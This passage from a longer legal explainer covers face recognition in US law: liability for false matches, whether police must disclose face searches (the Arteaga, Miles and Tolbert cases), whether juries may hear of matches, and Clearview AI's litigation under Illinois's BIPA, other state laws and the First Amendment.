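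A Florida case is more helpful to plaintiffs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Someone who was falsely matched could draw the same distinction by challenging the missing threshold or the misleading percentage rather than the name the software returned.

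The type of harm may still be a problem, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, while a wrongful arrest often causes lost liberty, lost wages and distress. Murphy's alleged injuries in jail would fit the law better than a night in a cell, though he would have to show that the software's design led to them. The European Union's new product liability directive, due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It does not list loss of liberty as a separate kind of damage, so a wrongly arrested person might recover for a psychiatric illness but not for the days in jail.

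## Must police tell judges and defendants about a face search?

American police have no general duty to tell anyone about a face search. The Constitution bars them from misleading the judge who signs a warrant and requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that helps the accused, but courts are still deciding when either rule covers a face search. Disclosure also affects lawsuits over wrongful arrests, because people who never learn of a search cannot ask for its candidate list or show that the warrant affidavit left out the search.

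### How often defendants find out

In 2024 *The Washington Post* obtained records from police departments in 15 states on more than 1,000 criminal investigations that had used face recognition over the previous four years. The newspaper also read arrest reports and interviewed people who had been arrested. The ACLU's Ohio brief quotes its conclusion that the authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" about the software. The review covers only departments that provided records, so it cannot give a national rate. Departments that conceal searches from defendants are probably less willing to show them to a reporter, so the failure to inform defendants may be more common than the review found.

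Officials may not know whether their own police have used a face search. A Cleveland-area fusion center, which shares intelligence among police forces, ran 975 face searches for 158 agencies in nearly six months, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. Officials would not name the agencies. Cleveland's public safety director told the station that the city was not using the technology, although one of its homicide detectives had relied on it in a murder case.

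The main constitutional protection comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later decisions extended the rule to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness and to evidence known only to the police. A face search can help the defence if its list of possible matches includes a more plausible suspect, if the software ranked the defendant low, or if the search explains why a witness picked him.

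But evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the outcome, and the prosecutor makes that judgement before the defence has seen the evidence. Willie Allen Lynch, the Jacksonville man convicted over a $50 drug sale, lost a *Brady* claim in a Florida appeals court in 2018 because he could not show that the other people on the candidate list, whose pictures he had never received, looked like him. The Supreme Court also held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors need not disclose evidence undermining their witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty, and most American convictions come from guilty pleas.

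Washington and Maryland have passed laws requiring disclosure of face searches to criminal defendants. Detroit's police must now attach a report on the search to their warrant requests. New Jersey's courts have done the most to work out what information about a search the defence should receive.

### What New Jersey requires

Detectives investigating a robbery in New Jersey used a face search to find a picture of Francisco Arteaga, which led to his identification and the charges against him. His lawyers asked for 13 specific items about the search. They supported the request with a declaration from an expert, who said nobody could assess the result without knowing about the model, its training data and its performance on similar images. A trial judge refused to make the state disclose the details. In June 2023 an appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* and ordered the state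 to produce all 13 items.

Another trial judge then ordered the state to disclose the same 13 items to Tybear Miles, who was charged with murder. The state appealed, and on 24 June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously upheld most of the order. But the court rejected a fixed checklist and held that what a defendant is entitled to depends on the facts of the case (*State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale, 2026).

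| What the court ordered in *Arteaga* | What Miles gets |
|---|---|
| Software's name, maker, version and year | Yes |
| Source code | Not unless he shows a particular need |
| Facial measurements the software uses, and their weights | Not specifically addressed; no, if proprietary |
| Error rates and how the maker calculated them | At least the publicly available documents |
| Results in NIST's tests | Yes |
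| Original probe image and all edited copies | Yes |
| Matched photograph with its score, and the candidate list | Yes; the state had already disclosed part |
| Explanation of the scores | Yes |
| Database's size, sources, access rules and privacy policy | Information about the database, extent unspecified |
| Analyst's report, notes, name and training | Yes |

Miles's case was difficult for the defence. After someone shot Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in June 2021, an informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded two blocks away. The informant recognised two men, known as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and gave police their Instagram accounts. An officer ran a face search on Fat Daddy's profile picture and reported "a positive match" for Miles. The documents the defence received seem to show two searches, each with ten results. Miles was eighth in one, and pictures of him were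 the first five results in the other. The state police had no record of a request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

In *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (Signorelli, 2025), the prosecution argued that none of this mattered, because the informant's information would have led police to Miles's sister and former girlfriend anyway. Both recognised him in images from a shop near the scene, and neither saw a picture from the search. This is a reasonable point, since his sister could recognise him without software. But the images were from about 90 minutes before the shooting, and no witness identified Miles as the gunman.

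Fasciale answered that the police had chosen to use face recognition, so Miles was entitled to examine what they had done. Miles could use the details to question the identifications, criticise the investigation or suggest that someone else was guilty. The last use looks weak here because the other candidates resembled a man in an Instagram profile, and no camera had recorded the shooting. A bystander's note giving the gunman's surname as Collins might help Miles more. Pointing to the other candidates would be a much stronger argument if the probe image had shown the culprit, as it usually does.

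The justices refused, for now, to order the release of the source code. They followed *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey case about DNA software, in which the state first had to show a good reason for secrecy and the defendant then had to show a particular need. A judge weighs how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether a court order could protect the company's secrets. Miles had no expert declaration like Arteaga's, and his lawyer told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me". Withholding the code may do little harm, because a neural network's code reveals little about why it ranked one face above another. The probe image and the candidate list can reveal a weak match even to someone who knows nothing about programming.

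According to Fasciale, this basic information will usually be the minimum needed for a fair trial. That should help other defendants in New Jersey, but Miles already knew about the search from the police file. If an officer leaves a search out of the file, the defence still depends on the prosecutor to ask whether there was one.

### The Cleveland affidavit

In *State v. Tolbert*, police did not tell a judge about the face search. On 14 February 2024, cameras in Cleveland recorded a man in dark Adidas clothes following Blake Story along East 152nd Street and shooting him twice. The gunman then headed back towards number 403, a three-storey apartment building. Story apparently walked home, where paramedics found him dead the next day. Six days after the shooting, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of the building and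 visit a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the fusion center, which ran them through Clearview.

The search returned at least eight photographs, not all of the same person. An email passing on the results called Qeyeon Tolbert a "likely match". Detective Michael Legg then swore an affidavit saying that police had "received an identification" through the fusion center and learned that the man was on parole at number 403, Apartment 1. Legg did not mention face recognition or the other candidates. A judge signed the warrant that day, and police found a pistol and a black Adidas outfit in the apartment. A grand jury charged Tolbert with aggravated murder.

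Tolbert's lawyer, Brian Fallon, asked the court to exclude the evidence. He argued in *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected* (Fallon, 2024) that any judge reading the affidavit would have thought the fusion center had identified Tolbert. Clearview warned on every page of its report that the results were only leads and were not for use in "any court filing". In the same disclaimer, it told officers not to share the report outside their agency, which does little to encourage them to be open with a judge.

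Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed the evidence in January 2025. He likened the face search to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable", but he did not say whether Legg had been dishonest or reckless, or whether the rest of the affidavit justified the warrant. An appeals court declined in February to make him explain his decision, according to Law360's *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025). In September, the appeals court reversed the decision because he had not made those findings, and sent the case back for him to make them (Calabrese, *State v. Tolbert*, 2025).

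She also told him to consider *State v. Castagnola* (2015). In that case, a detective assumed that a suspect had looked up an address on a computer, then presented this as fact to get a warrant for the computer. The Ohio Supreme Court held that officers must disclose the basis of any significant inference so that the judge can test it. Tolbert's lawyers say Legg did the same thing as the detective when he presented a likely match as an identification.

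The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed again. According to the ACLU, the prosecutors argue that the sentence about the identification had no bearing on probable cause to search the apartment. Officers had watched the suspect use the building's front door, which the state says leads only to Apartment 1. The state also denies that a warrant application is a "court filing" of the kind Clearview's disclaimer mentions. The ACLU replies that the affidavit never said where the door led, so without the disputed sentence, the judge would have known only that the suspect used a building with several apartments.

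An honest affidavit might have given the judge better evidence than Legg's did. The police had traced the suspect to number 403 before the search, and the search then produced a man whose parole address was apparently in that building. Someone matched by mistake would rarely live there. Suppose, with invented figures, that the match had an even chance of being right, that half of correct matches would have an official address in the building, and that one false match in 10,000 would. The address would then raise the odds that the match was correct from even to 5,000 to 1. This assumes that whoever chose Tolbert's picture did not already know his address, and his lawyers dispute that the record police relied on listed the apartment. Even a correct match would identify only the man in the shop, whom detectives linked to the gunman by his appearance and walk.

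The state could therefore win under the usual corrected-affidavit test. But as the ACLU reads *Castagnola*, the court must exclude the evidence without considering a corrected affidavit if Legg hid his inference intentionally or with conscious indifference, so his state of mind may decide the case. The affidavit also refers to police sealing the premises in November 2022, 15 months before the murder. This looks like text left over from another case and suggests carelessness, though carelessness does not easily explain why he did not mention the software.

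The second appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026), and no ruling was known as of December.

### Is a match like an anonymous tip?

Prosecutors usually reply that a face match is only a lead, much like an anonymous call to the police. Officers can follow up a tip without knowing whether it is reliable. They argue that if officers then find good evidence, the case depends on that evidence, and the prosecutor has no reason to disclose how the investigation began. The state took this view of the search in Miles's case, calling it an "investigatory tool" that it would not use at trial. In a brief supporting the state, the New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police said the technology had played only a minimal role and cited the state's rule protecting the identity of informers (NJSACOP, 2025).

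Comparing a face search to a caller's tip works fairly well when the later evidence is independent of the search, such as a fingerprint, but less well when it is a witness's pick from a lineup, which the search may have tainted. Unlike the software, which uses only the picture, a caller who recognises a neighbour may know something else about the crime.

Comparing a face match to an anonymous tip can also support disclosure. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a judge who considers an anonymous tip weighs how reliable it is and whether police have confirmed any of it. The judge can do this only if the police disclose that it is a tip. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, Tolbert's own lawyers used the analogy to argue that an unverified match cannot establish probable cause. The reasons for secrecy also differ. Informers may face retaliation if they are named, whereas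 a software company mainly risks its trade secrets, which a court can protect by limiting who sees them.

The two sides disagree less about disclosing the basic facts of a search than about disclosing how the software works. Fasciale records that New Jersey's attorney general accepted that disclosing the image police had searched with, the matches and the general context was prudent. The police chiefs accepted that defendants could ask how officers had used the technology. Both mainly objected to giving the defence source code and other technical details unless the defence showed a need for them.

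### Can a jury hear about the match?

In September 2024, a Minnesota judge excluded a face match from the trial in *State v. Archambault*. Someone had stolen a television from a clinic in St Paul during the unrest after George Floyd's murder. An analyst ran a face search on a still from the security video and received 20 booking photographs. She ruled out several people by eye, decided that Gerald Archambault might be the thief, and passed on his name as a lead. She did not keep the search results.

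Minnesota courts admit a new scientific technique only if experts in the field generally accept it and the people using it followed a reliable procedure. Judge Andrew Gordon ruled that neither the FaceVACS software nor the analyst's process produced accurate results consistently enough. In a passage the ACLU quoted, he wrote that the algorithm "is designed to produce possibilities". The burglary charge stood because someone had independently named Archambault to the police.

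Gordon's decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned one product and one way of using it. His reasoning applies to any system that always returns a list, no matter how accurate its algorithm is. It would be weaker for software that returned only results meeting a high minimum score and had a known error rate on images like the one in the case.

Few courts have had to decide the question, because prosecutors seldom offer the match as evidence. Calabrese explains that the judge in Tolbert's case held no hearing on whether the technology was scientifically reliable, because prosecutors said they would not use the match at trial. Keeping a match out protects defendants from jurors who might trust the software too much. But a defence lawyer who wants to argue that the search influenced an eyewitness then has to tell the jury that software picked out her client.

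## On what grounds can people sue over photos that were already public?

The best ground is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires private companies to get consent before they collect face data. It protects the measurements of a face rather than the photograph, so it can apply even to a picture that was posted publicly. People in other states have mostly relied on older laws about publicity, computer misuse and unfair profit, none of which was written to cover faceprints. Clearview AI has faced claims under both BIPA and these older laws.

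### What Clearview sells

Clearview copies photographs from public websites, including social media accounts, and computes a faceprint from each face. When a customer submits a picture of a stranger, the system returns the other photographs it holds of that person, with links to their source pages. A search can therefore reveal someone's name, relationships, politics and religion, as Judge David Hamilton (2026) noted in *In re Clearview AI*, an opinion for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. A linked photograph on a church's website, for example, may reveal a person's religion, which the faceprint does not contain. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes Clearview's methods, says in its *Clearview AI Cover Letter and Report* (2023) that the company stores photographs with similar facial geometry together, which presumably makes searches faster.

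Clearview's collection held about three billion images in early 2020. Sources differ on its current size. The company's chief legal officer put it at more than 50 billion in a statement signed in February 2026, which appears in the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026). A US border agency's contract from the same year put it at more than 60 billion, according to FedScoop, and Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, says more than 70 billion. The highest figure is probably the latest, since the collection has kept growing and Clearview probably doesn't update all its sales documents at once. Seventy billion images would be eight or nine for every person alive, though many people will have none and others hundreds. Access is fairly cheap. North Port, a small city in Florida, expected to pay $11,400 for its police department's next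 year of searches, after a 60 percent discount.

Clearview's customers used to include private companies. By 2020 it had supplied its tool to more than 2,200 police departments, government agencies and retailers in 27 countries, according to a BuzzFeed News investigation cited in ITPro's *Clearview AI to end relationships with private companies*. The plaintiffs say it also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. In 2020, with lawsuits under way, Clearview told a federal court that it was cancelling every account outside government. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors, and a 2022 settlement with the ACLU restricts private access.

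### Who sued, and where

The lawsuits began after *The New York Times* published "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It" in January 2020. Few people in the database could have sued before then, because they had no way of knowing they were in it. Some websites also objected. Twitter demanded that Clearview stop taking photographs from its site and delete those it had, Newcomb (2020) reported in *Fortune*.

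| Court | Who sued | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois state court | The ACLU and other groups, May 2020 | BIPA |
| Federal court in Chicago | Individuals, in eleven class actions | BIPA, publicity and computer laws of other states, unjust enrichment |
| Vermont state court | The state's attorney general, 2020 and again in 2025 | Consumer protection |
| California state court | Activists and two campaign groups, 2021 | Publicity, privacy and unfair competition |

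The individuals filed their class actions in Illinois and New York, and a panel of judges that combines related federal cases sent eleven of them to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. They sued Clearview, its general counsel, its founders Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, and Macy's, which had been a customer. In the combined complaint, they proposed a class of everyone in the United States whose face data Clearview had held, with subclasses for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia.

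The California plaintiffs, who included immigrants' rights campaigners, sued in Alameda County in *Renderos v. Clearview AI*. The campaigners feared that police would use Clearview to identify people at protests. The plaintiffs' complaint was more about surveillance than money, and they had no statute like BIPA to rely on.

### What BIPA requires

Illinois legislators had fingerprints in mind more than faces when they passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), which opens by mentioning finger-scan payments at grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. The Act explains that people can change a stolen social security number but not their biology. Its duties apply to any private company that holds fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans or scans of face geometry.

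Such a company must publish a written policy on how long it keeps the data and how it will destroy them. It must destroy the data once it has achieved its purpose in collecting them, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The drafters evidently had customers and employees in mind. Most people in Clearview's database have never interacted with the company, and its purpose of identifying strangers has no natural end.

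Before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing that it is collecting it, why, and for how long. It must also obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically. Clearview can hardly comply, because it does not know who most people are when it computes their faceprints, but the Act has no exception for companies that would find it impractical to ask.

The company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data. As written, this ban has no exception for consent, so even a signed release would not lift it. Clearview might reply that it sells searches and keeps the faceprints to itself, but it could not run those searches without the faceprints.

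The Act also bars a company from disclosing the data unless the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person requested, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. It is debatable whether a Clearview search discloses a faceprint, since the customer sees photographs and links. Finally, the company must protect the data with reasonable care, and at least as well as it protects other confidential information.

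State and local government agencies are exempt, so an Illinois police department can run face searches without anyone's consent. Contractors are also exempt while they work for such an agency. That exemption does not clearly cover Clearview, because it built one collection of faces for all its customers, including private ones at first, rather than for a particular Illinois agency. Clearview has other defences, mainly that the First Amendment protects its searches as speech.

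### Why the photograph is exempt and the faceprint may not be

The companies' best textual argument combines two definitions in BIPA. A "biometric identifier" includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not a photograph. "Biometric information" means anything based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but excludes information derived from exempt items. The companies argue that because photographs are exempt, faceprints derived from them are exempt too.

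The weakness of this argument is that the exclusion for derived information appears only in the second definition. A list of measurements of someone's face is arguably a scan of face geometry, which meets the first definition whether or not it meets the second. Judge Edmond Chang took this view in *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal case about faceprints that Google allegedly made from photographs on its users' phones. Chang reasoned that an identifier is a set of measurements, whatever medium they come from, and that nothing in the Act limits scans to people who are physically present. His ruling came early in the case and does not bind Illinois courts.

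A face scanner is a camera with software, so a "scan" of a face can reasonably include measurements taken from a photograph, even though listing the word alongside fingerprints and retina scans may suggest a person standing in front of a machine. If measurements from photographs were exempt, a company could avoid the Act by photographing each visitor and measuring the picture a second later. Legislators who wanted to protect face geometry probably did not intend to allow that.

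On this reading, it matters little that the photographs were public. A woman who posts a holiday picture lets strangers look at it, but she has not signed a written release allowing a company to measure her face. Clearview could have copied the same picture and indexed it by its caption without collecting anything BIPA covers.

### What a violation is worth

A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. The fixed sums matter because hardly anyone could show that Clearview's copying had cost them money. The court can also order the company to pay legal fees and to change its conduct.

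In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court removed the main obstacle to claiming damages under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act by ruling that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. A theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent, and his mother sued. The park argued that he was not "aggrieved", as the Act requires, because nobody had stolen or misused the print. The court disagreed, reasoning that people cannot replace their thumbprints, so making them wait for a theft before suing would protect them too late.

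*Rosenbach* left open how many violations a company commits when it scans the same person repeatedly. The court addressed this in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had scanned her finger for years to see her pay records. White Castle argued that her claim dated from her first scan after the Act took effect in 2008, so she had sued too late. The court held, by four votes to three, that each scan was a new violation. The ruling allowed Cothron's suit to proceed, but it also multiplied what White Castle might owe, which the company estimated at more than $17 billion for 9,500 workers. The court acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability", as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) recounts, but said that damages were discretionary and that any further remedy was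 up to legislators.

In August 2024 they amended the Act. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which the person can recover "at most" once. An Illinois resident with 50 photographs online, each of which Clearview has scanned once, would see the maximum award for collection fall by 98 percent:

| Method of counting | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
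|---|---|---|
| Per scan (*Cothron*) | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Per person (2024 amendment) | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The plaintiff might argue that 50 different photographs produce 50 different faceprints, and so 50 identifiers. That argument is weak, because a factory worker's thumb also gives a slightly different reading each time, and legislators clearly meant a worker's repeated scans to count once. The plaintiff would have a better chance of increasing the award by relying on the limits on disclosure. The amendment allows one recovery for repeated disclosures "to the same recipient", which suggests that each new recipient could mean another recovery. If a search does disclose a faceprint, and ten police departments had received this person's, the maximum for reckless violations would rise from $5,000 to $55,000.

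The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending cases, including those against Clearview. Several trial judges held that it did not, but the Seventh Circuit reversed them in *Clay v. Union Pacific* on 1 April 2026. In Illinois, an amendment without a stated start date applies to pending cases if it changes only procedure or remedies, but not if it changes substantive rights. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court found that the amendment affected only damages and did not change the standards of liability. The amendment could cut a plaintiff's claim from $250,000 to $5,000, but the court reasoned that nobody had been entitled to the larger sum because judges had always had discretion over damages.

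*Clay* is a federal court's reading of an Illinois statute. It binds federal trial judges in the circuit, but state judges can disagree, and the Illinois Supreme Court has the final word on what the amendment means.

Even one payment per person could ruin Clearview. If a million Illinois residents were in its database and each received $1,000, the company would owe $1 billion. Hamilton records that the lawyers for the class valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024.

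### Why plaintiffs may prefer to say they were unharmed

Under *Rosenbach*, people can sue in Illinois courts without any injury beyond the violation itself. Federal courts are stricter because the US Constitution limits them to cases where the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm. This requirement, called standing, usually helps defendants, but it worked against Clearview in *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021).

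Melissa Thornley sued Clearview in Illinois state court, and the company moved the case to federal court. She dropped it and filed a narrower suit that relied only on the ban on profiting from face data and covered only people who had suffered no harm beyond the violation of their statutory right. Clearview moved that case to federal court too. Contrary to what one would expect, the company then argued that Thornley had alleged a real injury, and she argued that she had not.

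Coleman sent the case back to state court, and the Seventh Circuit agreed in January 2021. The appeals court had already held that collecting biometric data without consent, or keeping them unlawfully, could be a concrete harm. As Thornley described it, her claim under the general ban on profiting from such data involved no concrete harm, because she did not allege that the sales had harmed her in particular. Plaintiffs can therefore influence which court hears their case by choosing which of BIPA's duties to invoke. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI files to re-argue remand in biometric data privacy case* reports that Clearview asked for a rehearing, and that Hamilton had conceded that the precedents did not yield a "consistently predictable rule or standard".

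A plaintiff in state court avoids the risk of losing because she can't show an injury, and her lawyers keep control of a case that a federal panel might otherwise combine with others. But to stay in state court, Thornley gave up the claim about consent, the most obvious one against Clearview, and a judge with discretion over damages may award little to plaintiffs who say they were not harmed.

*Clay* may send more cases to state court. Federal courts can hear an individual's claim under state law only if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The person with 50 photographs could meet that requirement when each scan counted separately, but a $5,000 claim does not. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026), by a law firm that represents employers, notes that courts may have to reconsider whether they have jurisdiction. Large class actions are more likely to stay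 in federal court because their usual threshold is $5 million in total, and just over 1,000 people with $5,000 claims would pass it.

### Claims for people outside Illinois

BIPA gives no claim to someone in Ohio or Texas whose face Clearview scanned in the same way. In the combined federal case, Coleman called the claims from California, New York and Virginia "novel and untested", and Hamilton agreed, because none of those states' laws specifically dealt with biometric data.

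All three subclasses invoked laws against the commercial use of a person's identity. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to stop businesses from putting someone's face in an advertisement without permission. Clearview does not use anyone's face to advertise its software, but its product consists of faces, and California's statute covers using a photograph or likeness "on or in products" as well as in advertising. New York's law covers use "for the purposes of trade". This wording gives plaintiffs a respectable argument, which in California could bring them $750 each, any profits from the use, and punitive damages. A court might still doubt that Clearview exploited the commercial value of one face among billions, since no customer subscribes to see that face.

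The Virginia subclass also relied on the state's Computer Crimes Act. This claim is harder to make because Clearview opened pages that anyone could open, and the class did not accuse it of hacking or of tricking anyone into giving it access. Clearview may have broken the websites' terms of use, but those are agreements with the websites, and the people in the photographs usually cannot enforce them.

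Everyone else in the country could only request a declaration of their rights and claim unjust enrichment, which asks a court to take back a gain that the defendant ought not to keep. Hamilton called the unjust enrichment claim "speculative", although it seems to fit a company that built its business on other people's photographs. The objectors to the settlement could not name a biometric privacy class action in which a court had granted an injunction on this ground. The rules also differ from state to state, which makes the claims difficult to try together. Coleman had already dismissed the New York version because that state's publicity statute displaced it. The payments would be small in any case, about $1.13 each if 200 million Americans shared Clearview's entire value as of January 2024.

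A constitutional privacy claim comes closest to what people object to. The federal Constitution restrains governments, so it is little use against a private company, but California's constitution also protects people from private businesses. Under *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), the plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of it. The second is the hardest to show when the person in the photograph made it public.

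The best reply is that people expect strangers to see a picture, but do not expect a stranger to be able to use a photograph taken in the street to find every other picture of them. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar idea about police surveillance in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that people can have a privacy interest in a long record of their movements even though others could have seen them at each place. *Carpenter* limits only the government, and a California court need not extend its reasoning to a company, but it does show that prior public exposure does not always defeat a privacy claim. The objectors in the federal case wanted to preserve constitutional claims in other states too. Hamilton thought those claims were about as speculative as the ones for unjust enrichment, because state courts read their privacy provisions so differently.

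Vermont's attorney general sued Clearview under consumer protection law, which does not require a particular person to show a loss. In September 2020 Judge Helen Toor let most of the state's first suit proceed. According to VTDigger (2020), she accepted that scraping photographs without their owners' consent and against the websites' terms could be an unfair or deceptive practice. She dismissed a claim under a law against acquiring data by fraud because the state had not sufficiently alleged fraudulent means.

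The state sued again in April 2025, objecting that the database included Vermont's children (Vermont Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI*, 2025). This time Clearview won without a ruling on whether its conduct was unfair. The state conceded in Vermont Superior Court that Clearview was not based in Vermont and could not be sued there over just any matter, so it had to show that this dispute arose from the company's own dealings with Vermont. Judge Daniel Richardson dismissed the case in December 2025 because Clearview "conducts no substantial business in Vermont and never has", VTDigger reported. Copying residents' photographs from servers elsewhere was not enough to give the court jurisdiction. On that reasoning, a company could collect photographs of all of a state's residents and avoid its courts by having no customers there.

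Hamilton notes that Clearview has extended its opt-out programme to states including California and Virginia to comply with their newer privacy laws. But Virginia leaves enforcement to its attorney general, and California lets individuals sue mainly over data breaches, so neither law gives people much basis to sue over the scraping itself. New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but it had not become law when Hamilton wrote in July.

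## Does free speech protect a search engine for faces?

No court has accepted that free speech protects a search engine for faces. Two judges in Chicago rejected Clearview's First Amendment defence to claims under BIPA, and California courts later rejected a related argument. But the Chicago rulings came early in their cases, and no appeals court has reviewed them. Clearview has also argued that Illinois law does not reach its conduct and that statutory exemptions apply, and courts have not yet decided some of these defences.

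### Clearview's argument

The ACLU's suit in Illinois state court asked for a court order rather than money. Clearview's lawyers included Floyd Abrams, who had represented *The New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case. In Clearview AI's *Defendant’s Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, filed in October 2020, they argued roughly as follows:

1. The photographs are public. People chose to post them, and nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a picture on an open web page.
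2. Gathering and analysing public information is speech.
3. A rule that requires consent first therefore restricts speech. Clearview cannot ask people whose names it does not know, so for Clearview the rule amounts to a ban.
4. The rule singles out one kind of content, so it must pass strict scrutiny. The state has to show a compelling interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it, and it has no such interest in hiding what people have already published.

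The second step relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, so that drug companies could not use them for marketing. The US Supreme Court struck the law down and wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Drug companies could still have learned the same facts by asking doctors one at a time. In Clearview's view, Illinois was similarly penalising it for being efficient, since nobody had objected to a large team of researchers comparing photographs by hand.

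Clearview also compared itself to Google and Baidu. Federal trial judges have treated those companies' search rankings as protected opinions about which pages are worth seeing.

*Sorrell* helps Clearview less than that quotation suggests. Vermont had let many other people use the prescribing records and had singled out marketers, whose message it disliked. The justices said that a law allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would be a very different case. BIPA is closer to that kind of law. Its consent rule covers most private companies whatever they want to say, though it exempts government contractors and some banks. The comparison with Google is also imperfect. Google ranks pages by how useful it thinks they are, while Clearview tries to establish whether two pictures show the same person, which is a question of fact. But the First Amendment protects statements of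 fact too, so this difference alone does not defeat Clearview's argument.

### What the Chicago judges decided

Judge Pamela Meyerson ruled for the ACLU on 27 August 2021, but she accepted part of Clearview's argument. According to EFF, a digital rights group that supported the ACLU, she wrote that making a faceprint "involves expression and its predicates", which deserve some protection. Law Street Media's *Clearview AI Cannot Use First Amendment as Defense in ACLU’s Privacy Suit* reports that she refused to apply strict scrutiny because BIPA's exemptions did not seem to favour any viewpoint. Illinois restricted faceprinting "not for what it expresses, but for the risks it poses", in a passage quoted in JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI’s motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021). Clearview could still collect and republish public photographs and say who it thought was in them.

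Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reached the same result in the federal class action on 14 February 2022. Her opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022), puts more weight on the difference between a photograph and a faceprint. According to the plaintiffs, Clearview copied public pictures and also harvested biometric data that were not public. Its process therefore had "both speech and nonspeech elements".

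Both judges applied intermediate scrutiny, a standard between strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and the lenient review that ordinary business regulation receives. Coleman took her version, a four-part test, from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Burning the card expressed an opinion, but the government had a reason to protect draft cards that was unrelated to that opinion.

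| What the state must show | The judges' answer | The main objection |
|---|---|---|
| It has the power to make the rule. | Clearview did not dispute this in the federal case. | None |
| The rule serves an important interest. | People cannot replace their biometrics if someone misuses them. | The faces were already on public view. |
| That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. | Illinois is concerned with privacy and security. | A faceprint threatens privacy because of what it tells people. |
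| The rule limits speech no more than necessary. | Companies can make faceprints if they get consent. | Clearview cannot get consent from strangers. |

The objection to the third answer is serious, because a faceprint harms privacy only by helping someone put a name to a face. But a wiretap also harms privacy only by revealing what people say, and legislators can ban wiretapping without disapproving of what people say on the phone. The Supreme Court has since given Illinois some support in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating in the United States, and treated keeping Americans' data from China as a goal unrelated to the content of anyone's speech.

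Clearview probably has its best chance on the fourth part. Under intermediate scrutiny a state need not choose the least restrictive rule, but in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) the Supreme Court expected it to show that gentler measures would not work. Illinois could have let people opt out, for example. But an opt-out helps only people who know they are in the database, and before January 2020 hardly anyone did. Meyerson blamed the damage to Clearview's business on the company itself for having "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints". Her reasoning is a good answer to a complaint about unfairness, but it does not settle whether the rule restricts too much speech.

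Neither ruling was final. The ACLU's case ended in a settlement in May 2022. The class action is open again because the Seventh Circuit rejected its settlement in July 2026, so Clearview could still raise the free speech defence after discovery or on appeal.

### Is making a faceprint like making a recording?

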